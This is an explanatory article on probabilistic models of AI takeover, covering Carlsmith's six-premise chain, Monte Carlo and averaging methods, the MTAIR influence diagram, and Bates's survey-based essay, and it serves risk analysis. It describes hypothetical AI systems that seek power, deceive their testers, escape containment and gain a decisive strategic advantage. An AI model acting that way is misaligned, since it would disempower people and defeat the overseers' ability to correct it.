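# Probability models of AI takeover that replace single estimates with distributions

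## The six-premise argument and how a distribution replaces a single number

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems outside human control take power away from humanity and keep it. This has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. One common approach is to break the event into steps, judge how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these conditional probabilities. The product is the joint probability, the chance that every step happens.

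In the simplest version, the probability of each premise is a point estimate, a single number with no range around it. Somebody who writes "40 percent" may be nearly sure of that figure, or may find 10 and 80 percent almost as believable, and the product is the same either way. Since 2021 a handful of researchers have tried to keep that information by replacing each number with a distribution and calculating how widely the joint probability then spreads. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project did this with a large map of the arguments, and several essayists did it with a much shorter chain of premises. Their inputs are mostly opinions that people gave in 2021 and 2022, and using distributions does not make those opinions better informed.

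### Carlsmith's chain

The short chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures realistically open to humanity.

The premises concern what Carlsmith called APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's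 sense but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. He deliberately set the bar for capability low and accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

| Link | What has to be true by 2070, given the links above | Carlsmith's number in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
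| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
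| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the "about 5 percent" that people quote from the report. The six-premise structure is called the Carlsmith model, whatever numbers an analyst puts into it.

Carlsmith gave brief reasons for each figure. The 65 percent on the first premise was his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other Open Philanthropy studies, including one by Ajeya Cotra that put more than 65 percent on "transformative" AI by 2070. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought anything under about 10 percent was strangely confident. He gave the second premise 80 percent rather than more mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the valuable work, leaving little need for a system that plans with a view of the wider world.

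He was less sure about the third premise. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but thought it much less clear how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before release, unless they actively deceived their testers. He gave the fourth premise a higher probability because, if the incentives are strong and safe systems are hard to build, less careful developers will probably deploy risky ones and put pressure on everyone else to follow. He weighed this against the likelihood of "warning shots", smaller failures that prompt a response, and the strong interest of companies and governments in avoiding trillion-dollar accidents.

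The fifth premise concerns containment, meaning whether people can stop things from getting worse once they have gone badly wrong. Carlsmith put the probability that they fail at 40 percent. A trillion dollars of damage, which he reckoned was roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control, but he also thought that a world that had reached that point would be in a dire position. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the sixth premise.

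He considered the total uncertain. When he tried low-end and high-end numbers for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. He also built a rough model that sampled values from a range for each premise. This narrowed the spread a little, though he noted that it failed to capture certain correlations. The original argument therefore already included the idea of using distributions for the premises, in two footnotes.

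In an appendix he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. The agreement with the six-premise version is weak evidence that the number of steps does not distort the estimate, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent and was by then used to thinking in six steps. He also said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all the premises.

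In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent. The note in the report gives only the new total, so readers can't tell from it which premises he had changed his mind about. Open Philanthropy had also asked outside reviewers to comment on the draft, and they supplied their own probabilities, which gave later analysts a small set of estimates to sample from.

### The prize question

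A prize prompted much of the later work. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced an AI Worldview Prize for analysis that would change its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, posed two questions about dates and one about risk: given that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, how likely is it that humanity goes extinct, or drastically curtails its future potential, because it loses control of AGI?

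The fund's position was 15 percent, which was Beckstead's own subjective probability. He described it as fair betting odds, meaning he would be roughly indifferent between betting for the proposition and betting against it. Analysts have since disagreed about which average of a wide distribution fits that description. The fund offered 500,000 dollars to anyone whose published analysis moved the figure down to 7 percent or up to 35, and 1.5 million dollars for moving it below 3 or above 75. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's estimates were pretty reasonable, though the total was perhaps somewhat low. He more or less invited entrants to work on Carlsmith's premises, saying he would probably update if someone convinced him that their probabilities should be much higher or lower.

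The fund's 15 percent can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5 percent, because his estimate includes a 35 percent chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070, while the prize question is conditional on the technology arriving. Dividing his 5.1 percent by the 65 percent probability of his first premise removes that difference and gives 7.9 percent, which is close to the fund's lower threshold of 7 percent.

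The deadlines also differ. Carlsmith's catastrophe has to happen by 2070, whereas the prize required only AGI to arrive by then and allowed the catastrophe to come at any later time. Carlsmith said that later dates would raise his estimates, but he did not say by how much.

The two questions also concern slightly different technology. Beckstead defined AGI by its effects, as a transformation as profound as the one that would follow if, for any job a human can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. An APS system needs to outperform humans at only some powerful tasks, but it must also plan and understand power. An economy that ran entirely on specialised software with no strategic awareness would count as AGI for the prize but contain no APS systems. Both questions exclude human misuse. Beckstead listed the concentration of power in human hands as a separate danger,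 and Carlsmith excluded scenarios in which AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways.

The contest was due to run until December 23. The fund's team resigned on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, then added a note to the announcement saying it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would pay out the prizes.

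Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, revived the idea on a much smaller scale. Its contest offered $225,000 across six prizes and asked almost the same conditional question about catastrophe (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It accepted work first published on or after September 23, 2022, so people could enter essays they had written for the defunct contest. The judges' answers ranged from about 5 percent to about 50 percent. One criterion particularly suited people who worked with distributions, because an essay could count as informative if it changed the shape of a judge's probability distribution, even if the central estimate stayed the same.

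Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest received 135 submissions. Alex Bates won a third prize of $25,000 for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that runs the Carlsmith model on answers from a survey of 42 people. Schukraft adds that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries, and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

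### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying six distributions together by hand is awkward, so analysts usually approximate the answer with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values many times. For the Carlsmith model, it works as follows.

1. Give each link a distribution. This may be a range that one person finds plausible, or a collection of answers that many people gave to the same question.
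2. Draw one value at random for each link. A first pass might produce 70, 90, 25, 60, 10 and 95 percent.
3. Multiply the six values. In this case the joint probability is 0.9 percent.
4. Record the result and start again with fresh draws, several thousand times.
5. Sort the recorded results and summarise them, for instance by an average, or by the share that falls below 3 percent.

On each pass, the computer picks one value for each link and multiplies them to get a probability of takeover. It does not simulate a future in which AI takes over or fails to. The finished histogram therefore shows how uncertainty in the inputs carries through the multiplication. People disagree about whether it also describes a range of possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous.

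The procedure accounts for parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure the analyst takes as given. It does not account for structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model has the right steps and combines them correctly. For example, drawing more samples cannot show whether a takeover could happen without one of the six premises.

If the computer draws a value for each link separately in step 2, it treats the links as independent, so a low value for one doesn't affect the value drawn for the next. But people's opinions about the links may be related. Somebody who thinks safe systems are easy to build may well also think that accidents are easy to contain, and separate draws would ignore that connection.

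### Three averages

A simulation leaves the analyst with thousands of joint probabilities, and there are several ways to boil them down to one.

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the point halfway between the two middle values if the number of values is even.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1, and 1 percent is odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of odds averages *n* probabilities by converting each into odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the *n*-th root. The result, *O*, corresponds to a probability of *O* / (1 + *O*).

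Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 50. Their arithmetic mean is 25.5 percent. The geometric mean of their odds is the square root of 1/99, or about 0.10, which is a probability of 9.1 percent. The two averages differ because a given change in probability multiplies the odds by a larger factor near 0 or 100 percent. If the first forecaster drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean only falls to just over 25 percent, but that forecaster's odds shrink about tenfold and the geometric mean falls to about 3 percent. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, and an answer of exactly 100 percent has no finite odds, so analysts have to adjust such answers before using this method.

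### Two links worked through

The three averages can differ even in a chain of two links. If each link has a probability of either 10 percent or 90 percent, with equal chances, and the links are independent, there are four equally likely combinations.

| First link | Second link | Joint probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.099 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 0.099 |
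| 90% | 90% | 81% | 4.263 |

The arithmetic mean of the four joint probabilities is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4, or 25 percent. Using the average of each link as a point estimate gives the same figure, since 50 percent of 50 percent is 25 percent. The mean of a product of independent quantities always equals the product of their means.

The median is 9 percent because both middle values are 9. The four odds multiply to about 0.00042. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of that, 0.143, which converts to a probability of 12.5 percent.

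For a single link, the three averages are the same. The mean of 10 and 90 percent is 50 percent, the median is 50 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds, 1/9 and 9, is 1, which is also 50 percent. The averages differ only after the links are multiplied, because multiplication turns symmetric inputs into skewed results. One high link and one low link give 9 percent, while two links of 50 percent give 25 percent. Three of the four combinations fall below the mean of 25 percent, and the fourth, at 81 percent, is far above it.

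The averages differ more in longer chains. Six such links have 64 equally likely combinations. The arithmetic mean is 1.6 percent, which again equals the product of the links' averages, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are both about 0.07 percent, roughly twenty times lower. One combination, with all six links at 90 percent, has a joint probability of 53 percent and contributes just over half of the arithmetic mean.

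## The MTAIR project's map of the argument as an influence diagram

The calculations above take Carlsmith's six premises as given and vary only their probabilities. Other researchers started with the disagreements behind those probabilities. One person may put 40 percent on the fifth premise, the failure of containment, and another 5 percent, because only the first expects AI to improve itself within weeks, or because they disagree about whether one developer could get far ahead of the rest. You can't tell which from the percentages alone. These researchers therefore think an analyst should map the disputed questions, and how the answer to one affects the next, before asking anyone for a probability.

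People were drawing such maps well before Carlsmith wrote his report, and the problem they were working on is still open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

### Two forerunners

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, borrowed two kinds of diagram from risk and decision analysis. A fault tree starts from the outcome to avoid and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. An influence diagram shows how some events affect later ones and includes decision nodes for choices people can make.

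The catastrophe in their model begins with a "seed" AI that improves itself until it far exceeds humans in every respect. It happens only if six conditions hold: superintelligence is reachable by self-improvement, somebody builds the seed AI, containment fails, humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

At this level the model resembles Carlsmith's chain, but further down it branches. For example, the seed AI might be a new design or an emulation of a human brain, and the emulation route requires somebody to scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run it. The decision nodes include boards that review risky research, support for safety research and restrictions built into the AI. The node for encouraging safety research has 30 arrows leading out of it, because Barrett and Baum distinguished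 three approaches to safe goals, five ways each could fail and two periods in which the failure could happen. They thought the policy's effect might differ in every case, so quantifying it would require 30 estimates.

Barrett and Baum supplied none. Their variables are simply true or false, and they thought rigorous probabilities would take a lot of further research.

They were also unsure about some of the gates and marked two of them "AND/OR?". One of these gates combines four safety measures that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during training, and anything else. If any one of these measures is enough for safety, a problem arises only when all four fail, but if safety needs all four, a single failure is enough to cause one.

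The choice of gate can greatly change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four measures has a 50 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The overall chance of failure is then about 6 percent under an AND gate (0.5 to the fourth power) and about 94 percent under an OR gate (1 minus that figure). Replacing each 50 percent with a distribution would not show which gate to use. Barrett and Baum suggested running the model with every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each combination, which extends the idea of a distribution from the parameters to the structure.

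The other forerunner was a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It laid out some of the main "cruxes" in the debate about AI risk, meaning questions on which a different answer would change someone's overall view. The diagram was informal and included no way to calculate anything. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project set out to extend it and make it quantitative.

### How the MTAIR map works

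Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, which began with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The team presented a preliminary version in a 2021 series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and a fuller account in a 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. They took the structure mainly from existing literature and revised it after comments from outside researchers.

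The MTAIR project built its map in Analytica, a program in which the diagram is also the model. Each node represents an uncertain quantity or a disputed claim, and related nodes are grouped into modules. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change the estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. For instance, an arrow runs from the date of human-level AI to the number of breakthroughs still needed to reach it. An early date doesn't cause the number to be small, but someone who expects an early date should probably also expect few remaining breakthroughs.

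The arrows can't form a loop. That makes the model easier to compute but leaves out some plausible feedback, such as early AI systems raising economic output, which could fund more AI research.

Most of the map depends on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the team's term for machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information processing that humans do, or can quickly learn to. Many systems could meet this standard collectively. HLMI is closer to the AGI in the Future Fund's prize question than to an APS system because its definition doesn't require planning or an understanding of power.

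### Analogies and general priors

The first module collects evidence about how hard it is to make an intelligent system a little more intelligent. It draws on human evolution, machine learning, human culture and history, the history of AI, and the human brain. It also has nodes for general beliefs about intelligence, such as whether it makes sense to compare minds on a single scale.

The team combined the evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method for working out which of several hypotheses a set of observations favours. Here the hypotheses are that further improvements are easy and that they are hard. The classifier treats whether a claim about, say, the brain is true separately from how relevant it would be to AI, though people often confuse the two.

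If the human neocortex has a uniform architecture, that would suggest that one fairly simple algorithm can produce many abilities. As a purely hypothetical example, this claim about the neocortex might have a 60 percent chance of being true if improvements are easy and a 30 percent chance if they are hard. Somebody who began at 50 percent for "easy" should then move to 67 percent if they learn the claim is true and 36 percent if they learn it is false. If they are only 80 percent sure of the claim, the weighted result is about 61 percent, so even strong confidence about the brain changes the conclusion about AI only modestly.

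The method is "naive" because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent once the hypothesis is fixed, which is a strong assumption here. Another node concerns the small size of the human genome, which some people also take as a sign that the brain's design is simple. If the two observations reflect the same underlying fact, the classifier counts that fact twice.

The module passes four results to the rest of the map: how difficult improvements are around the human level, whether they become rapidly harder beyond it, whether intelligence has a practical upper limit not far above ours, and whether progress depends mainly on existing intelligence or on outside processes such as slow physical experiments.

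### Paths to high-level machine intelligence

The next part of the map estimates when HLMI will arrive and what kind it will be, starting with hardware. The computing power available to a project in a given year is its budget divided by the price of computation, and both change over time. The budget begins at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. If a government mounts a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, the budget rises to about 1 percent of the richest country's GDP.

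The diagram then sets out six specific, competing routes to HLMI, including evolutionary algorithms, ordinary deep learning and brain emulation, plus a seventh category for methods nobody has thought of yet. Each usually needs both enough hardware and the right software or data. For the hardware, the team relied heavily on comparisons from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

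The model takes the earliest date on which any route succeeds. The team noticed that this biases the result toward early dates, because if the estimates for the separate routes contain independent errors, the earliest estimate is likely to be too early. Each route has the opposite bias, because it produces HLMI only when its last requirement is met, and the latest of several estimates is likely to be too late. The team didn't know which bias was larger, so they corrected neither.

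They also planned a cruder estimate based on past projects. Their example used three ambitious scientific efforts: nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Two of these succeeded in a combined total of roughly 88 years of work, which gives a success rate of about 2.3 percent a year. The model then lowers the annual chance as years pass without success, using the formula

P = 1 / (Y + m)

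where Y is the number of years people have been trying and m is a constant. The team chose m so that the cumulative chance of success would reach 50 percent after about as long as the base rate implies, which is 44 years in this case. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI arguably began, the chance of HLMI arriving in 2022 comes out as 1 / (66 + 44), or 0.9 percent. A comparison with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions instead gives about 0.3 percent.

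The team called the three-project example dubious, but it is one of the few places where a reader can follow the map all the way from an assumption to a probability. The two answers differ by a factor of three because they use different comparisons, and neither takes into account how AI is progressing.

### How capabilities advance afterwards

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains the modules on what happens around and after HLMI, which produce four results. The first two are whether capabilities jump suddenly around the arrival of HLMI and whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes almost vertical. The other two are how fast the economy grows and whether many comparable systems share the capabilities or a few have most of them.

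The team used these four results to summarise the published views of the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, along with the views of a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
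| Capabilities spread among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about whether there will be a sudden jump and whether a few systems will dominate. A survey that asked only about an explosion would count them as agreeing.

A jump could happen in several ways. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, there would be a jump if a system with slightly too little computing power were far less capable than HLMI, rather than almost as capable. If software comes last, a final insight might make everything else work at once. The team gave brain emulation as a likely example, because a project that is 99 percent complete presumably has far less than 99 percent of a working emulation's abilities.

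These modules also simplify by treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, though the team acknowledged that the three can diverge. In their example, a language model's accuracy on some test rises from 99 to 99.9 percent as the model gets larger. This might continue a smooth trend on the test, yet the larger model might be able to plan over a year where the smaller one can plan over only a day. Whether that counts as a jump depends on which quantity the node refers to, so two experts who expect exactly the same thing to happen could give it different probabilities.

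### Learned optimisation, safety research and outcomes

Capable systems are dangerous in this model only if something also goes wrong with their goals. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* deals with one way this could happen. Training may produce a "mesa-optimiser", a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that objective may differ from the one developers chose for training. Getting the two to match is the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want.

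The team followed this with posts on safety research in November 2021 and on failure modes in December. The map shows two broad ways to avoid misaligned HLMI. Researchers might solve inner and outer alignment beforehand, doing more foundational research if they need it, or they might build systems that accept correction, so that people can fix mistakes as they appear. The map connects different safety research programmes to different parts of this argument. This is meant to help a funder see what a programme would have to achieve to reduce the risk.

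The diagram has two main catastrophic outputs. In the first, a single misaligned HLMI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world, and causes an existential catastrophe. The second, loss of control, covers "creeping" failures, in which people may gradually lose control of events without any one system or group seizing power.

### One route to catastrophe

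The neocortex claim from the first module shows how a technical dispute can travel through the map.

1. **Uniform neocortex.** The input is evidence from neuroscience. The node passes the probability of the claim to the classifier.
2. **Difficulty of improvement.** The classifier combines this with the other analogies. A uniform neocortex makes it more likely that improvements are easy and do not become rapidly harder beyond the human level.
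3. **Intelligence explosion.** This takes in the difficulty result, the arrival of HLMI, the upper limit on intelligence and the question of outside bottlenecks. On the software route, an explosion follows if somebody develops HLMI, improvements don't become rapidly harder, no limit lies just above the human level, and progress depends on intelligence more than on physical processes.
4. **Takeoff speed.** If there is an explosion, the model assumes that the economy also grows at an ever faster rate. The growth rate then feeds into the question of who holds the technology.
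5. **Distribution of HLMI.** Fast growth makes it harder for lagging projects to catch up by imitation, and gives leaders more reason to keep discoveries secret. Both make it more likely that a few projects hold most of the capability. An explosion alone doesn't settle the matter, because every project might accelerate together.
6. **Misaligned HLMI with a decisive advantage.** The branch on learned optimisation and safety research joins here. If the leading system is misaligned and nobody can correct it, its lead makes it easier for it, or a coalition around it, to take over.

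In the Carlsmith model, the questions about speed and concentration mostly affect the containment link, where Carlsmith summarized them in a single estimate of 40 percent. The map lets two people find the step where they disagree, but it doesn't show who is right, and each extra step requires another judgement.

### Numbers and expert elicitation

The map was only partly finished in the 2021 posts. The hardware calculation and the estimates from past projects had explicit formulas, and the classifier was running in the software. Other nodes had placeholders. For example, the node for whether a system with slightly too little hardware would be much less capable than HLMI used a fixed probability for each type of HLMI. For economic growth without an explosion, the team planned to use a lognormal distribution, which can spread an estimate over several orders of magnitude.

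In some places the MTAIR researchers had not yet settled what they wanted to measure. They had no agreed definition of a fundamental breakthrough, for example, though they suggested that "few" remaining breakthroughs might mean up to two major paradigms and nine smaller advances, and an "intermediate" number might mean three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 advances. For approaches that borrow from cognitive science, they asked readers how to model the chance that the software would work.

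The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and for their views on the diagram's structure, then use Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the downstream results. A user could choose a subset of the experts, take a weighted average or substitute their own numbers. The team had built a dashboard for this, but when they published the posts, the quantitative half of the project was still largely planned and they had done little formal elicitation. In the meantime, they treated readers' comments as a form of expert elicitation. Comments can reveal a missing question or a confusing node, but commenters are self-selected and mostly don't give probabilities, so their comments can't show how opinion is distributed among experts.

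By June 2022, the summary report described an initial software version that could take in probability estimates. MTAIR presented a quantitative model in 2023.

### Extracting the network automatically

Building the map took a team of researchers many months, so it is hard to do the same for every influential argument. In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) proposed having language models do much of the work. The system, AMTAIR, turns written arguments into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities much like MTAIR's, with a conditional probability table for each node.

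A conditional probability table lists how likely something is for each combination of answers to the questions it depends on. The table below does this for Carlsmith's fourth premise, assuming that APS systems are possible. The 65 percent is his estimate, and the other three figures are invented.

| Strong incentives to deploy? | Safe systems much harder to build? | Chance of power-seeking that does over a trillion dollars of damage |
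|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 65% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 2% |

To get the overall chance of such damage, the computer weights each row by the probability of its combination and adds the results. Carlsmith puts strong incentives at 80 percent and the difficulty of safe systems at 40 percent. If the 40 percent applies whether or not the incentives are strong, the total is 27.4 percent. The first row contributes 20.8 percentage points, the only part included in Carlsmith's chain.

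A node with *k* yes-or-no questions feeding into it needs a table with 2 to the power *k* rows. If each of the six premises depends on all the earlier ones, their tables have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 rows in total, and Carlsmith's six headline numbers fill six of them. Those six rows are enough to reproduce his 5 percent, but not to work out how much a policy that weakened the incentives would reduce the chance of damage, because that depends on rows the chain never uses.

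AMTAIR first uses a language model to break the text into a hierarchy of claims and causes, in a format called ArgDown. It then extracts probabilities, adds them to the structure in an extended format called BayesDown, and builds the network from the result. Meyer tested it on Carlsmith's report and says the extraction succeeded, taking minutes of computation instead of weeks of manual work. The intended uses include comparing the networks behind different worldviews, estimating the effects of policies and updating the probabilities from prediction markets.

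It is less clear how far to trust the networks. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary, and the thesis's abstract claims success without giving an error rate. Carlsmith's report is also an unusually convenient test, since he numbers his premises and puts a percentage on each. Most writing about AI risk does neither, so a program has to infer more of the structure and the numbers, and human reviewers have less to check its output against.

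## The case that uncertainty makes a low-risk world more likely

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates kept Carlsmith's short chain nearly as it was and began by collecting numbers, whereas the MTAIR researchers tried to get the questions right first. Bates has a background in health economics, where cost-effectiveness models routinely use distributions. Bates posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, under the name Froolow, as an entry for the Future Fund's prize.

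The essay's main claim is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is below 3 percent. The fund had promised its largest prize to anyone who moved its estimate that far, and Bates accepted that the claim was radical. The essay bases the claim on opinions that people interested in AI risk already hold, rather than on a new argument about AI, and argues that they have been combining those opinions wrongly.

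The essay later won one of the two third prizes in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, though Schukraft wrote in the announcement that a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners.

### The method from the Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning alien civilisations. On modest assumptions about how well they could travel and how much they would alter their surroundings, we should see signs of them, but we see none. One proposed answer is that civilisations destroy themselves before they spread. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replied in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this explanation works only if almost every civilisation destroys itself. Even if 99 percent did, the survivors would leave the puzzle much the same.

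Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the puzzle comes from ignoring uncertainty. The usual calculation, the Drake equation, estimates how many civilisations there should be by multiplying several quantities, such as the number of planets per star that could support life. Using a single reasonable guess for each quantity can easily give a large number. But if some of the quantities might be many orders of magnitude smaller than the guess, there is also a good chance that nobody else exists. They concluded that, even before anyone looked at the sky, it was not at all unlikely that we would be alone in the Milky Way or in the observable universe.

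Bates illustrates the point with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, or none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but finding no aliens should not be surprising, because there was a 50 percent chance of it.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied the idea to the Drake equation. They collected published estimates of each quantity in the equation, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation that repeatedly drew one estimate per quantity at random and multiplied them together. Each product is a synthetic estimate, because it usually combines numbers from several people who may never have agreed with one another.

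Bates says the method matters for problems that meet three conditions:

1. The final estimate comes from multiplying conditional probabilities.
2. People are unsure of those probabilities, often by several orders of magnitude.
3. One possible outcome differs enormously from all the others.

An existential catastrophe clearly differs enormously from the alternatives, and Bates thought that opinions about AI varied widely enough, though probably less than opinions about alien life. The evidence that AI risk is a product of conditional probabilities was weaker. It came from a search of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related forum LessWrong for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability. The eleven models found were Carlsmith's own and ten from reviews of his report, which gave different probabilities to the same six premises. Well-known work by Eliezer Yudkowsky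 and Nick Bostrom did not qualify because it gave no probabilities.

Carlsmith's chain was the only model of its kind in those archives, but that is not enough to show that the danger itself has the structure of a chain. The comparison with the Fermi paradox is also inexact, because the Drake equation produces a number of civilisations, while Carlsmith's chain already produces a probability.

### The survey

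Carlsmith's numbers did not quite fit the prize question, which allowed a catastrophe at any date and took the arrival of AGI as given. Bates therefore dropped the first step, on whether the technology arrives, and wrote a survey to get new numbers for the rest. To separate loss of control from misuse, Bates also added a step for the probability that nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task. Bates thought Carlsmith's model mixed the two dangers, although Carlsmith had set misuse aside.

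Forty-two readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten answered. Fourteen described themselves as full or marginal experts. These communities take a strong interest in AI risk, so the sample is weak evidence of what AI researchers or the public think.

| Link, given the links above | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
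| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives an AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI systems receive inputs that put them in a position to do great harm | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
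| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six links** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Answer when asked directly for the overall risk** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The figure for each link is a geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability. This average doesn't work with answers of 0 or 100 percent, so Bates changed them to 1 and 99 percent, on the grounds that people who wrote them must have meant "almost certain". Bates left other answers unchanged, so someone who wrote 99.9 percent counts as more confident than someone who wrote 100.

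The experts and the full group disagree most about containment. If the experts had given 57.0 percent for that link instead of 75.9, their product would have been 22 percent, closing about two thirds of the gap between the two groups.

The question about deliberate misuse makes the term "low-risk" somewhat misleading, because the estimate covers only the danger of AGI escaping control. A respondent who sees an 80 percent chance that a person will order an AGI to do something catastrophic gives the misuse link a probability of 20 percent, which lowers the product and helps create a "low-risk" estimate. Without this link, the product for all respondents would be 30 percent instead of 18.7 percent.

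Bates admitted several mistakes in the survey's design. It did not tell respondents to assume that no other existential catastrophe would happen first. Some assumed this anyway and others did not, which Bates thought would make the answers slightly too high on average. Respondents also understood "alignment" in different ways. Seven expected AGI only after 2070 and three expected it in 2070, although the prize question concerned AGI that arrives by 2070. Bates kept their answers because they did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

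Respondents could give only a single number for each link, even if their real view was more complicated. Some said, for example, that they thought a high value and a low value were both more likely than anything in between. The distributions therefore measure how much respondents disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. Forty-two people who all wrote "50 percent" would produce no spread, even if none of them had any idea of the answer.

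### Why a high draw does not make up for a low one

Bates believes that people who multiply point estimates usually assume, implicitly, that if one link turns out lower than their best guess, another will turn out higher and the errors will roughly cancel. This is about right for small errors. Three links at 60 percent multiply to 21.6 percent, and links of 50, 60 and 70 percent multiply to 21 percent. But if the links are 25, 60 and 95 percent, which also average 60, the product is only 14 percent.

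In the essay's example, a chain has six links, each with a best guess of 60 percent, and their product is just under 5 percent. If the first four draws are 60 percent and the fifth is 10 percent, the product of those five is 1.3 percent, and a final draw of 100 percent leaves it unchanged.

The reason is that a probability can't be more than 100 percent. A draw of 10 percent instead of 60 divides the product by six, while a draw of 100 percent instead of 60 multiplies it by only about 1.7. To offset one 10 percent draw, four of the other five links would have to be 100 percent.

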